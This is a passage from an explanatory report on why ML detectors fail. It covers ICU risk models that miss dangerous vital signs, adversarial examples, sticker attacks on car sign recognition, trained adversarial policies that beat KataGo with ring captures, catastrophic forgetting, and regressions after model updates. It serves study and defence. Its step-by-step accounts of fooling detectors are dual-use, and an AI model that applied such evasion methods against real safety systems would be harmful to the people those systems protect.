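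The researchers repeated the test on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with ten possible answers each. The smaller Qwen3-VL-4B scored 31.5% with the pictures and 24.4% without. When the researchers damaged the pictures, its accuracy rose very slightly on average. The model's limited use of the pictures explains this better than extreme robustness does, because damaging pictures it barely used could not do much harm. A detector that relies on a shortcut can pass a robustness test in the same way if the test leaves the shortcut intact.

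### Hospital patients who get worse

Some inputs are realistic but so rare that an ordinary test set contains almost none. In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (2025), Pias, Afrose and colleagues created such cases for models that predict whether a patient in intensive care will die in hospital. The models use 48 hours of measurements, such as heart rate, blood pressure and blood sugar. The researchers trained them on 21,139 records from a public American database, in which 13.2% of the patients had died.

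They then took the records of five patients who had survived and whose measurements were all in the healthy range. In each record they replaced one measurement, such as the breathing rate, with dangerous values for the whole 48 hours and left the rest unchanged. They also tried changing two or six measurements at once, and made 12 records in which one or three measurements gradually got worse. A model passed if its estimate of the risk of death rose above its alarm threshold. For the neural network in the first row of the table, which reads each vital sign separately, that threshold was 0.22.

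| Model | Caught with one dangerous measurement | Caught with several | Caught when gradually worsening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network that first processes each vital sign separately | 22% | 69% | 4 of 12 |
| Neural network that processes them together | 38% | 46% | 8 of 12 |
| Logistic regression | 38% | 6% | 4 of 12 |

Pias and colleagues put the overall miss rate at 66%. The first network hardly reacted to very fast breathing, giving an average risk of 0.05. It gave a risk of at most 0.08 to patients with a body temperature below 34 °C. It also gave a risk of 0.01 to a patient with a brain injury who opened their eyes and spoke normally but did not move at all in response to stimulation. When the researchers changed the record to show some movement, the risk rose to 0.58, even though this condition is less serious.

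The failures of logistic regression are the easiest to explain. This model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so its risk estimate can only rise or only fall as a measurement increases. Very slow and very fast breathing are both dangerous, but the model can't rate both as higher risk than normal breathing. Thirteen of the 17 types of measurement also had negative weights. When the researchers raised six measurements to dangerous levels together, the estimated risk was lower than for the healthy patient in every case.

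A neural network can learn that very low and very high values of a measurement are both dangerous, but only from examples. Most measurements in the training data lay near the middle of their range, and for any single measurement, the patients who died looked much like those who survived. Most of the 16 units in one layer of the second network barely responded when blood sugar changed. Giving the deaths more weight in training, or generating extra cases from the recorded deaths, helped little because the additional cases contained no new kinds of emergency. A transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, reacted to more of the dangers but still missed very slow breathing and high temperatures.

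The ordinary test set had given little warning of this. It came from the same hospital records as the training data, and its distance from that data was 12.4 by a standard measure, compared with 33.4 for the artificial cases with several dangerous measurements. Pias and colleagues also tested models that predict whether patients will survive breast cancer for five years. One was right on 49% of their artificial cases, although other researchers had widely reported an accuracy of 90% for patients who died.

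Some of the artificial patients with one changed measurement may hardly ever occur in reality, because a person whose oxygen is dangerously low for two days will rarely have a normal heart rate and normal breathing throughout. Doctors reviewed only 18 of the 177,507 cases, and the researchers labelled the rest using published ranges. They also counted every dangerous record as a death. But intensive care staff notice and treat drops in blood sugar, so most such patients may survive. Predicting a low risk of death would then be accurate, even though it would not alert staff to the danger.

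These were research models, so the 66% does not directly measure the performance of any product on sale. But the experiment shows that a model can do well on held-out records and still fail to respond to a sign that any nurse would act on. Pias and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, applying simple medical rules first, so that an obviously dangerous measurement triggers an alarm whatever the model's score. They warn that writing such rules for measurements that change over time takes a lot of work.

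### How tiny changes add up

The changes described so far were not chosen to defeat the detector. Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish tests like ImageNet-C, which measure a detector's average performance over common kinds of damage, from tests with adversarial inputs, which measure its performance under the most harmful change someone can find within a certain limit. A detector can do well on the first kind of test and terribly on the second.

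The mathematics is simplest for a detector that computes a weighted sum. If x₁ to xₙ are the inputs, for instance the brightness of each pixel, and w₁ to wₙ are the weights, the score is

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose that nobody may change any input by more than a small amount e. Changing one input by e moves the score by e times the size of its weight, up or down depending on the direction. The score falls furthest if every single change pushes it down, and the total fall is then

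largest fall = e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

The limit e stays the same however many inputs there are, but the sum in brackets grows with each added input. Random changes, by contrast, mostly cancel out, because about half of them raise the score and half lower it. The table gives an example in which every weight is 0.01 or −0.01 and every input changes by 0.01, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

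| Number of inputs | Fall if all changes work together | Typical movement if they are random |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.1 |

If a picture with 10,000 pixels scores 0.6 above the threshold, random changes of this size would almost never cause a miss. Coordinated changes would, because they would leave the score 0.4 below the threshold, even though no pixel changes by more than one hundredth of the range from black to white. Real detectors with more inputs usually have smaller weights, so their scores don't grow as fast as in the table. This doesn't affect the ratio between the two columns, which is the square root of the number of inputs when all the weights are the same size.

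Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed this account in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They trained a weighted-sum classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it was wrong on 1.6% of the test images. After they shifted each pixel by a quarter of the black-to-white range, in whichever direction favored the wrong answer, it was wrong on 99%. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits easily because the originals are almost pure black and white.

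The same method, which treats a neural network as roughly a weighted sum near each image, made a network misclassify 89.4% of altered digits. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%, so its owner could not have caught them by looking for low confidence. Training on images with random noise left the error rate at 86% or higher, as expected if random changes mostly cancel out. Training on adversarial images reduced the error rate to 17.9%, but only against the attack used in training. Some theoretical results suggest that this kind of robustness can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

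The account is exact for weighted sums but at best incomplete for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined how the output of deep networks changes between an ordinary image and its adversarial version. A weighted sum's output would follow a straight line, but the networks' output bent, and it did so more often in the adversarial direction than in a random one. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) adds that some weighted-sum classifiers are not vulnerable to adversarial examples.

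Another explanation is that networks learn patterns that help tell the categories apart but can be erased or reversed by a tiny change. In support of this, researchers have trained working classifiers entirely on adversarial images, which would be impossible if the alterations were meaningless noise. On this view, the patterns that adversarial inputs exploit are much like shortcuts. The two explanations are compatible, because a network could pick up many faint patterns of this kind and an attacker could change them all slightly at once.

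### Stickers on stop signs

In 2018, researchers showed that an attacker who can't adjust every pixel in a car's camera image can get a similar effect by putting stickers on a stop sign. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports that this attack hid the sign from the detector it was designed to fool in 63.5% of tests, but from other detectors in only 18.9%. All the detectors were research models, not the software in commercial cars.

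Wang and colleagues tried the attack, along with two later ones, on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. Since carmakers keep their software secret, the team designed the stickers on public research models and hoped they would work on the cars. They put up stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs on the roof of a parking garage and drove past each at 5 mph, three times per combination of car, sign and sticker design. The cars recognised every unaltered sign. Of the 30 combinations with stickers, 28 never fooled a car, and the other two, which involved the stop sign and the same car, worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for detectors other than the one an attack was designed for.

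Part of the explanation may be that many cars remember signs. The team showed each car a normal sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. A car with such a memory needs to detect the sign only once during its approach, so the stickers have to work every time the car could detect it. If the car gets ten independent chances and the stickers defeat each one with a probability of 90%, the probability that they hide the sign for the whole approach is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

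Consecutive images of the same sign are not fully independent, so the effect in practice is smaller. When Wang and colleagues added a simulated memory to research models, the average success rate of the three attacks fell from 39% to 13%. But the memory also makes false alarms more likely, as a lower threshold does. A single error is enough to make the car detect a sign that does not exist, and one of the attacks succeeded at this 64% of the time, compared with 12% for hiding a real sign.

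But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that was fooled had it. The carmakers' software may differ too much from the research models the team used to design the stickers, but nobody outside the companies can check this.

The 6.7% is also a poor estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve. An attacker could test several designs on the target model of car and keep the one that worked, instead of picking at random from the 30 combinations. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes signs that consistently fooled one commercial system under real driving conditions. The slow speed in the parking garage may also have helped the cars by giving them more time to detect each sign than they would have on a road. The experiment does refute the idea that an attack that works on research models will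 generally work on cars.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Critics of this research object that attacks like these hardly ever happen. The road attacks that Wang and colleagues review were all demonstrations by researchers. Someone who wants drivers to miss a stop sign can take it down. That requires no knowledge of machine learning and also affects human drivers. Fog, glare and unusual angles are much more common dangers for a pedestrian detector than patterns designed to fool it. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that speech recognition researchers have long worked mainly on street noise and background chatter for the same reason.

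The objection is weak for detectors aimed at people who gain by evading them. Spammers, malware authors and users of "humanizer" programs already disguise their work to get past detectors, and they can easily keep trying. A person putting stickers on a road sign, by contrast, gets few attempts, usually can't see how the cars react, and makes no money from it. How often a detector receives adversarial inputs therefore depends much more on people's incentives and opportunities to make them than on how easily researchers can fool it in a laboratory.

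Even where attacks are common, laboratory tests may use the wrong kind. Most tests limit how far each pixel may change so that a person won't notice the alteration. But a spammer's message can look quite odd as long as it gets past the filter and the recipient still understands the offer. A filter that withstands tiny changes may fail against a complete rewording. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite a proposal to redefine the problem to fit real attackers better.

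Research on adversarial attacks can still be useful for systems that nobody is attacking. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence against adversarial images, though other researchers had already defeated it, made a network's answers considerably more stable under ordinary changes such as noise, blur and small camera shifts. Adversarial tests can also reveal that a detector depends on something its makers never intended. Researchers found this kind of dependence even in programs that play the board game Go far better than most people.

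## Go programs that lose to a pattern amateurs can see

KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any human professional. Yet Wang, Gleave and colleagues found in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that it often fails to detect when an opponent is about to capture a large ring of its stones, a danger that a player with a few months' experience might spot. KataGo's neural network scores each position much as a sepsis model scores each patient, although it raises no alarms. A miss occurs when the score stays high while a group of stones is in danger, so KataGo does not defend the group.

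### How KataGo chooses its moves

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo's network gives each possible next move a probability of being the best one, and estimates the chance of winning from the current position. A search program then uses the network to explore possible continuations, adding one position at a time. At each of KataGo's own turns in these continuations, it follows the move with the highest value of

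average estimated chance of winning + a × p × √N / (1 + n)

The average covers the positions examined after that move, and p is the probability that the network gives the move. N is the number of positions examined beyond the current one, n is the number examined after that particular move, and a is a constant. The second term directs the search toward moves to which the network gives a high probability but which the search has hardly examined. On the opponent's turns, the search uses the same method to look for the moves that are worst for KataGo. After the search, KataGo usually plays the move it has examined most.

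Searching more makes KataGo stronger. Without search, it plays about as well as one of the 100 best players in Europe. Wang and colleagues estimate that it is much stronger than the best human when it searches 4,096 positions per move. But the search depends on the network. If the network wrongly rates a group as safe, it is likely to give attacks on that group a low probability, so the search barely explores them.

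### Training an attacker

Wang and colleagues built an attacker with the same kind of network and search as KataGo, but trained it differently. KataGo learns by playing against itself. The attacker played against a copy of KataGo that no longer learned, and trained only on its own moves. In its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could submit any position to that network but could not see the numbers inside.

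The attacker started with random moves and would have lost every game against KataGo at full strength, so the researchers first trained it against an early, weak version. They switched to a stronger version whenever the attacker won often enough. Later they also increased KataGo's search, up to 131,072 positions per move.

The first attacker exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. Without search, KataGo often passed too early and lost 99.9% of games against it. After the researchers added a rule against early passing, this attacker lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained a second attacker against the patched program, and it learned to use the ring pattern.

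Training the second attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. The attacker is a poor Go player and defeats KataGo only by exploiting a specific weakness. It played more than 2,300 games on a public server, where it ranked as a novice, and a novice among the researchers also beat it.

### How the ring attack works

The diagram shows a simplified position just before a capture. B and W are black and white stones, and dots are empty points.

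```
. W W W W W .
W B B B B B W
W B W . W B W
W B W W W B W
W B W W W B W
W B B B B B W
. W W W W W .
```

The empty point inside the ring is the last liberty of both the 16 black stones and the eight white stones they enclose. If Black plays there, Black captures the white stones and the ring gains eight liberties. If Black plays anywhere else, White takes that point and captures the whole ring.

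Wang and colleagues describe a game that KataGo played as Black, examining 1,600 positions per move. The attacker played badly from the start, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90%. On move 20 the attacker began to build a small square group, which a good player would consider lost, in one quarter of the board. Elsewhere it played near the edges and let KataGo take the centre.

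On move 74 the attacker started to use the apparently lost stones. Over more than 100 moves it surrounded KataGo's stones in the top left, which had looped around the small white group and joined up into a ring. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. It played elsewhere, and after the attacker's next move KataGo could no longer save the ring.

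In most of the games it lost this way, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the end. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture, too late to avoid losing. In a sample of games where KataGo searched 1,600 positions per move, its last chance to win came about six moves before the capture on average. When it searched ten million positions per move, that last chance came about eight moves before. The attacker had apparently learned to set traps that a deeper search would also miss.

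### Results against KataGo and other programs

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (network only) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps, but not enough to be a practical remedy. Searching ten million positions per move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer. The researchers also gave KataGo five board positions it could still have won, and it chose a losing move in each, even after examining a billion future positions.

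Without retraining, the attacker won much less often against other programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These results are still remarkable for a novice-level player, since the best humans almost never beat either program. The attacker was also at a disadvantage because its search still modeled its opponent as KataGo.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then used the method without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program, the strongest available on a public server, and also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would beat practically anyone. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, and other people have since used the same method to beat several other leading programs. So the weakness is much more widespread than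 the attacker's own results against other programs suggest.

### Why the network misjudges rings

David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network evaluates a group by passing information from each stone to its neighbours. In a ring of stones, the information can travel back to where it started. The network may then count the same liberties repeatedly and greatly overestimate the group's safety.

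Experiments support the idea that the ring itself matters. Wang and colleagues changed one or two stones in several positions to open the ring without changing the best moves or the fate of any group. Many versions of KataGo then gave a completely different estimate. In a discussion of *Go has been un-solved*, Wu adds that KataGo handles similar fights correctly when there is no large ring. The enclosed white stones alone are therefore unlikely to cause the errors.

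When the researchers broke the ring, two or three of the 256 channels (sets of values that cover the whole board) in the network's 26th layer changed sharply. Training on ring positions changed the same channels. The error becomes visible in these channels, but its cause may lie in an earlier layer.

Rings are rare in ordinary games, so KataGo encountered few of them when it trained by playing itself. Its way of judging groups is much like a shortcut, because it works in nearly all the training games but fails in a kind of position they rarely contained. Stronger versions of KataGo are not necessarily better at resisting the attack. As the attacker learned to beat strong versions, it won less often against an early, weak one. Wang and colleagues suspect that the weak version played many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and that some happened to save its stones.

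### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08% of games started from hand-picked positions with rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 games against a new version of KataGo that used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against this version, and the attacker won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, still by capturing rings.

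*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others more thoroughly by training new attackers against each defended program. For each program, the table compares an older attacker with the best of the new attackers trained against it, judged by games in which the program searched 65,536 positions per move.

| Defended program | Older attacker won | New attacker won |
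|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on hand-made positions | 0% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more such positions | 3% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | about 3% | 42% |
| Program with a different type of network | 2.5% | 78% |

The older attackers faced opponents that searched less, between 300 and 4,096 positions per move in the last three rows, which should have made winning easier. The new attackers also won more often when KataGo searched less. At 4,096 positions per move, they won 65%, 75% and 59% of games against the three versions of KataGo.

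KataGo's own defence went through two rounds. One new attacker used a different kind of ring that worked against the December version. Another used no ring and got KataGo to give away two stones even though a rule against repeating positions prevented it from taking one back. Wu added examples of both to KataGo's training. By May, the first attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 positions per move, and the second's from 91% to 0% at 512. Tseng and colleagues then trained an attacker that used larger, elongated rings. They started from an existing attacker and used less than 1% of the computing that had gone into the May version.

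For the second defence, the researchers automated the contest. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then the attacker against the improved KataGo. About 18% of KataGo's training games were against the attacker, and the rest were against itself. KataGo learned to beat each attacker in more than 95% of games, but the next one usually found another ring that worked. After the ninth round, the researchers also trained two attackers from outside the contest. These won 81% and 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move but only about 5% when it searched 4,096, so the defence made some attacks harder.

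For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues tested whether the type of network caused the error. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points and needs many layers to connect distant parts of the board. They trained a new program with a transformer, which can compare distant parts directly. It won two of three games against professionals but made the same kind of error. In one position on a small board, Black was winning, yet the program gave White an 80% chance of winning. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 2%. The program also became more vulnerable to the original attacker as its play improved during training.

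This is good evidence that convolution is not the only cause. Tseng and colleagues think training by self-play is a likely cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to correct a mistake they all share. They have not tested this directly, and a deeper transformer might do better.

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), Ju, Wu and colleagues obtained a more encouraging result with a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. They started games against the original attacker from 24 positions that already contained rings. The mixed network lost 24% of the games and a purely convolutional one lost 70%. But they did not train a new attacker, and for all the defences that Tseng and colleagues tested, results against older attackers poorly predicted how well a new one could do.

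### What the patches did not teach

The new rings differed in size, position and the shape of the stones inside. These differences hardly matter to a person, because capturing the enclosed stones in time defends against all the ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues say an amateur could do this virtually every time. KataGo learned from each set of examples but did not learn the general idea. In his comments on *Beyond the Board*, Wu classes even the unusual attacks on the nine-round version and the transformer as ring attacks.

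These patches would have looked successful if tested only on the attacks that prompted them. A more informative test is to let someone search for new failures after the fix. In Waymo's school bus recall, incidents similarly continued after the company had fixed the fault it had identified.

The win rates do not show how often KataGo makes such mistakes in ordinary play. Professionals and amateurs had used it since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them. Their attacker needed long access to a program that never changed, and it could steer each game for hundreds of moves toward the one pattern it needed. Malware authors can attack a detector in a similar way, but patients with sepsis are not trying to avoid detection. Pelrine's wins show that once someone has found a weakness, others may be able to exploit it without long access to the program.

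Go is also one narrow domain, and it is hard to tell whether the result overstates or understates how vulnerable other systems are. Tseng and colleagues expected Go to be easier to defend than most domains, because the rules allow only a limited set of moves and the programs already play far better than people. But a single lost group can decide a game, while many other systems can recover from one error.

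There is some room for optimism, because over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to beat them. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure, if researchers can find ways to produce them with less computing. The newest version of KataGo they attacked dates from May 2024, when its developers began releasing larger networks, so their results do not show how vulnerable later versions are.

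## Experiments on forgetting and on updates that break what worked

Each repair to KataGo required further training, which can damage abilities that a network already has. Developers face the same risk whenever they update a detector. Unlike the decline of the old Android malware detectors, this loss does not depend on any change in the world. The new version can miss the same case that the old version caught.

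### How new training overwrites old

The same weights in a neural network contribute to many different answers. Training adjusts these weights to reduce errors on the examples the developer supplies. If those no longer include the old examples, the network's answers to the old examples can get worse without the training procedure detecting it.

This can happen even in a filter with only two weights. Suppose the filter adds 0.7 to an email's score if the email contains a link and 0.3 if it threatens to close an account, and it flags scores above 0.6. A fraudulent email with both features scores 1.0. Newsletters with a link but no threat score 0.7 and cause false alarms, so the developer trains the filter further on newsletters alone, with a target score of 0. Training on an email changes only the weights of features that the email has, so the link weight falls to 0 and the threat weight stays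 at 0.3. The newsletters now score 0, but the fraudulent email scores 0.3 and gets through. Weights of 0 for a link and 1 for a threat would handle both kinds of email correctly, but training on newsletters never raises the threat weight because none of them contains a threat.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 how severe the effect can be. As French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, they trained a network on 17 sums that involve adding one until it got all of them right, then trained it on 17 sums that involve adding two. Within five rounds, it got only 20% of the old sums right. It got 1% right after ten rounds and none after 15. People forget more gradually, as in an earlier experiment where volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables.

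A network that fails every old question may still retain some of what it learned. Later researchers measured how long networks took to relearn the old material and found that they often needed very little retraining. In other cases, the networks had lost more of what they learned.

### Replaying old examples and protecting important weights

The simplest remedy is replay, which means mixing old examples into the new training data. If the developer trains the email filter on newsletters and old frauds together, the newsletters lower the link weight, the frauds raise the threat weight, and the filter reaches the weights that handle both.

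A developer who can't keep the old examples can instead restrict how far the weights move. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed a method called elastic weight consolidation. While the network learns a new task B, training minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

- L_B(θ) is the network's error on the new task, where θ stands for all the weights.
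- θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*ᵢ is its value at the end of training on the old task. The penalty grows with the square of the distance between them.
- Fᵢ is the importance of weight i to the old task. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) defines it as the average, over the old data, of the squared rate at which the log-probability of an answer changes with that weight.
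- λ sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that holds each weight near its old value, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter most. In the email filter, every old fraud has both features, so both weights matter equally. If the penalty is as strong as the pull of the newsletters, the link weight stops halfway, at 0.35. Newsletters then score 0.35 and the fraud scores 0.65, so the filter classifies both correctly, though the fraud only narrowly passes the threshold. Replay does better here because the penalty treats each weight separately and doesn't account for the fact that a rise in the threat weight could make up for a fall in the link weight.

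Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels in a different fixed way for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to every weight equally preserved the first task better but left the network unable to learn the second properly. When the penalty depended on each weight's importance, the network learned many tasks in a row, and its error rate grew only modestly. In a replication with the same title, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) also found much less forgetting, though the network learned new tasks slightly less efficiently. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) confirms that scaling the penalty by importance works significantly better than treating all weights alike.

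The method also helped a network that learned ten Atari video games in turn. The researchers gave it up to one point per game, with the full point for playing at human level or better. Its total never reached one point with ordinary training, but with the penalty it learned to play several games. The network also had help from a few weights reserved for each game and a component that recognised which game it was playing.

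### Forgetting in large language models

Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered replay impractical for large numbers of tasks because the store of old examples would have to grow with each one. For large language models, however, replay has turned out to be more practical than penalties. *MSSR* (2026) notes that a penalty requires reliable estimates of the importance of billions of weights, and *When to Review* (2026) notes that such penalties require far more computation than they do for small networks. Replay only changes the training data. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) calls it the most widely adopted defence.

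Language models can write the old examples themselves. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model on four tasks, one after another: addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and a variant of addition. With ordinary training, its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed as it learned the next. Having the model generate examples of the earlier tasks before each new one, and mixing these into the training, eliminated the forgetting.

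They also taught a model with a billion weights to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. To protect its other knowledge, they had it generate general text before the training, then penalised any change in the probabilities it gave to each next word of that text. Its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge hardly fell. A similar penalty on text from another model's training data worked equally well. But training on that borrowed text without the penalty caused more forgetting than no replay, perhaps because the text was new to the model. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a more favourable view of borrowed text, but also recommends combining it with such a penalty.

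Replay can't help a model that has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million weights on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 17,000 per weight. It could then improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model trained on 20 tokens per weight could improve its Spanish without that loss. Companies often train small models on very large amounts of text because small models are cheap to run, so the models in inexpensive products may be the most prone to forgetting. However, all these experiments used models far smaller than the leading chatbots, and larger models had more spare capacity.

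Forgetting in models that companies release seems to be milder than the older experiments suggest. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared language models before and after further training in almost 30 combinations of model and training method. They counted the questions that each model answered correctly before the training and incorrectly after it. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, with larger losses on questions about culture. Some models also improved greatly in mathematics, and an average over all questions would have hidden the losses.

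Counting the individual questions that a model newly gets wrong can overstate forgetting, because some changes are luck. Suppose a model guesses on the same 40% of questions in a four-option test before and after an update. It will go from right to wrong on 0.4 × ¼ × ¾, or 7.5%, of all questions without having forgotten anything. Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of these changes, but their formula assumes that a question the model guessed on before is no more likely than any other to be wrong afterwards. Models probably keep guessing on many of the same questions, so the correction may be too small. Some of the remaining losses may also reflect changes in how a model responds rather than forgetting. One model trained further on computer code answered a question about the US president and then continued with lines of code, which made its answer hard to extract.

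### When a better version gets old cases wrong

A user of a finished product can see that the new version fails on a case the old one handled, but not what happened to the weights. Suppose a detector gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, and an update corrects 50 of its 100 errors but introduces 30 new ones. Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. The 30 new errors, called negative flips, make up 3% of all cases, or 3.3% of the cases the old version got right. Researchers use both percentages, so their figures are not always comparable.

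Accuracy also treats misses and false alarms alike. If 100 of the 1,000 cases are real, the 50 corrected errors could all be false alarms and the 30 new ones all misses:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases missed | 10 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Harmless cases flagged | 90 of 900 | 40 of 900 |
| Cases right | 900 | 920 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |

This is an extreme division of the errors, but the overall accuracy would be the same if the update had left sensitivity unchanged.

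Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured negative flips between successive versions of publicly available language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. These are their results for the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba:

| Test | Right before the update | Of these, wrong after it | Change in accuracy |
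|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro) | 1,245 | 365 (29.3%) | +2.1 points |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1,196 | 31 (2.6%) | +3.1 points |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 3,437 | 180 (5.2%) | +7.5 points |
| Programming (MBPP) | 296 | 40 (13.5%) | +2.8 points |

The new version was more accurate on every test, but on each it got some questions wrong that the old version had got right. Luck probably explains part of the 29.3%, because the models had to choose an option without working through the question, and the losses were concentrated among answers in which the old version had little confidence. Guessing can explain much less of the losses in mathematics, where the models had to produce their own answers. Sheng and Lu also switched off Qwen3's ability to reason at length before answering, so the rates may differ in normal use.

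Judging whether a passage answers a search query is a task closer to detection. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) gave successive versions of commercial and public models the same instructions for grading passages from 0 to 3, and compared the grades with people's. The effect of replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini depended on the instructions. On one collection of passages, the replacement reduced exact agreement with people from 55.8% to 35.6% under one set of instructions and raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% under another.

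Part of the cause may resemble a change of threshold. Yu and colleagues found that newer versions sometimes interpreted the criteria too strictly, gave too much weight to one aspect or matched keywords superficially. A customer might be able to correct excessive strictness by rewording the instructions, but only after noticing it. Overall agreement barely changed between runs of the Gemini models that the researchers ran three times, so random variation was not the explanation, at least for those models.

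### Users who had learned when to trust the old version

People who work with a detector learn where it tends to fail, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts which patients will need to return to hospital. The software is right 95% of the time, and over a year the doctor learns that its predictions for elderly patients are reliable. An update raises its accuracy to 98% but introduces errors on elderly patients. The doctor keeps trusting those predictions and so acts on the new errors.

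To test this, Bansal and colleagues hired people online to play a game in which an AI assistant labelled objects as defective or not. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and working out the answer independently earned nothing. The assistant was right 80% of the time, so players who always accepted would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To make money, they had to learn which objects it got wrong, such as blue squares.

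Halfway through the 150 rounds, the assistant's accuracy rose to 85%. For some players, the assistant now made errors on only a subset of the objects it had mislabelled before, for instance only small blue squares, and these players' earnings improved. For others, the assistant began to make errors on objects it had previously labelled correctly. These players did worse than if there had been no update, because they had to learn a new pattern.

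A player who knows the old error pattern perfectly accepts only the 80% of labels that are right and earns an average of 3.2 cents per round. Suppose all of the new version's errors fall outside that pattern. A player who doesn't notice the change still accepts 80% of the labels, but these now consist of 65% that are right and 15% that are wrong. The average falls to 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16, or 0.2 cents, even though the assistant now makes fewer errors.

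The game was much simpler than medicine, and the players could not become experts at the task. But it probably understates the problem for detectors in one way. Players learned immediately whether each decision was right, while someone who relies on a detector may never find out that it missed something.

Ordinary retraining does little to stop a new model from making mistakes the old one didn't. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples and then on 5,000 for three tasks, including predicting which patients would die in hospital. The larger training set improved the AUROC every time, but the new models were right on only 40% to 76% of the cases the old models had got right. These figures are probably worse than usual, because most product updates start from a model trained on more than 200 examples.

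Developers can reduce negative flips by penalizing them more heavily in training. Bansal and colleagues add an extra penalty for errors on cases that the old version got right. When the extra penalty equals the ordinary one, each of those errors counts twice. This preserved more of the old version's right answers with little loss of performance up to a point, after which performance fell. Training the new version to imitate the old one also reduces flips, but the new version can copy the old one's mistakes. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), other methods combine several models, or keep the old version running and choose between the two versions' answers for each case.

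Keeping the old model requires a way to decide when to use it. Sheng and Lu sent the 10% of questions that seemed most at risk back to the old model. In one trial this repaired 40% of the negative flips, but it can also discard right answers that only the new model gives. They tried the method on three updates, and accuracy clearly rose in only one, by 1.8 points on a small set of programming tasks.

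### Chatbot safeguards

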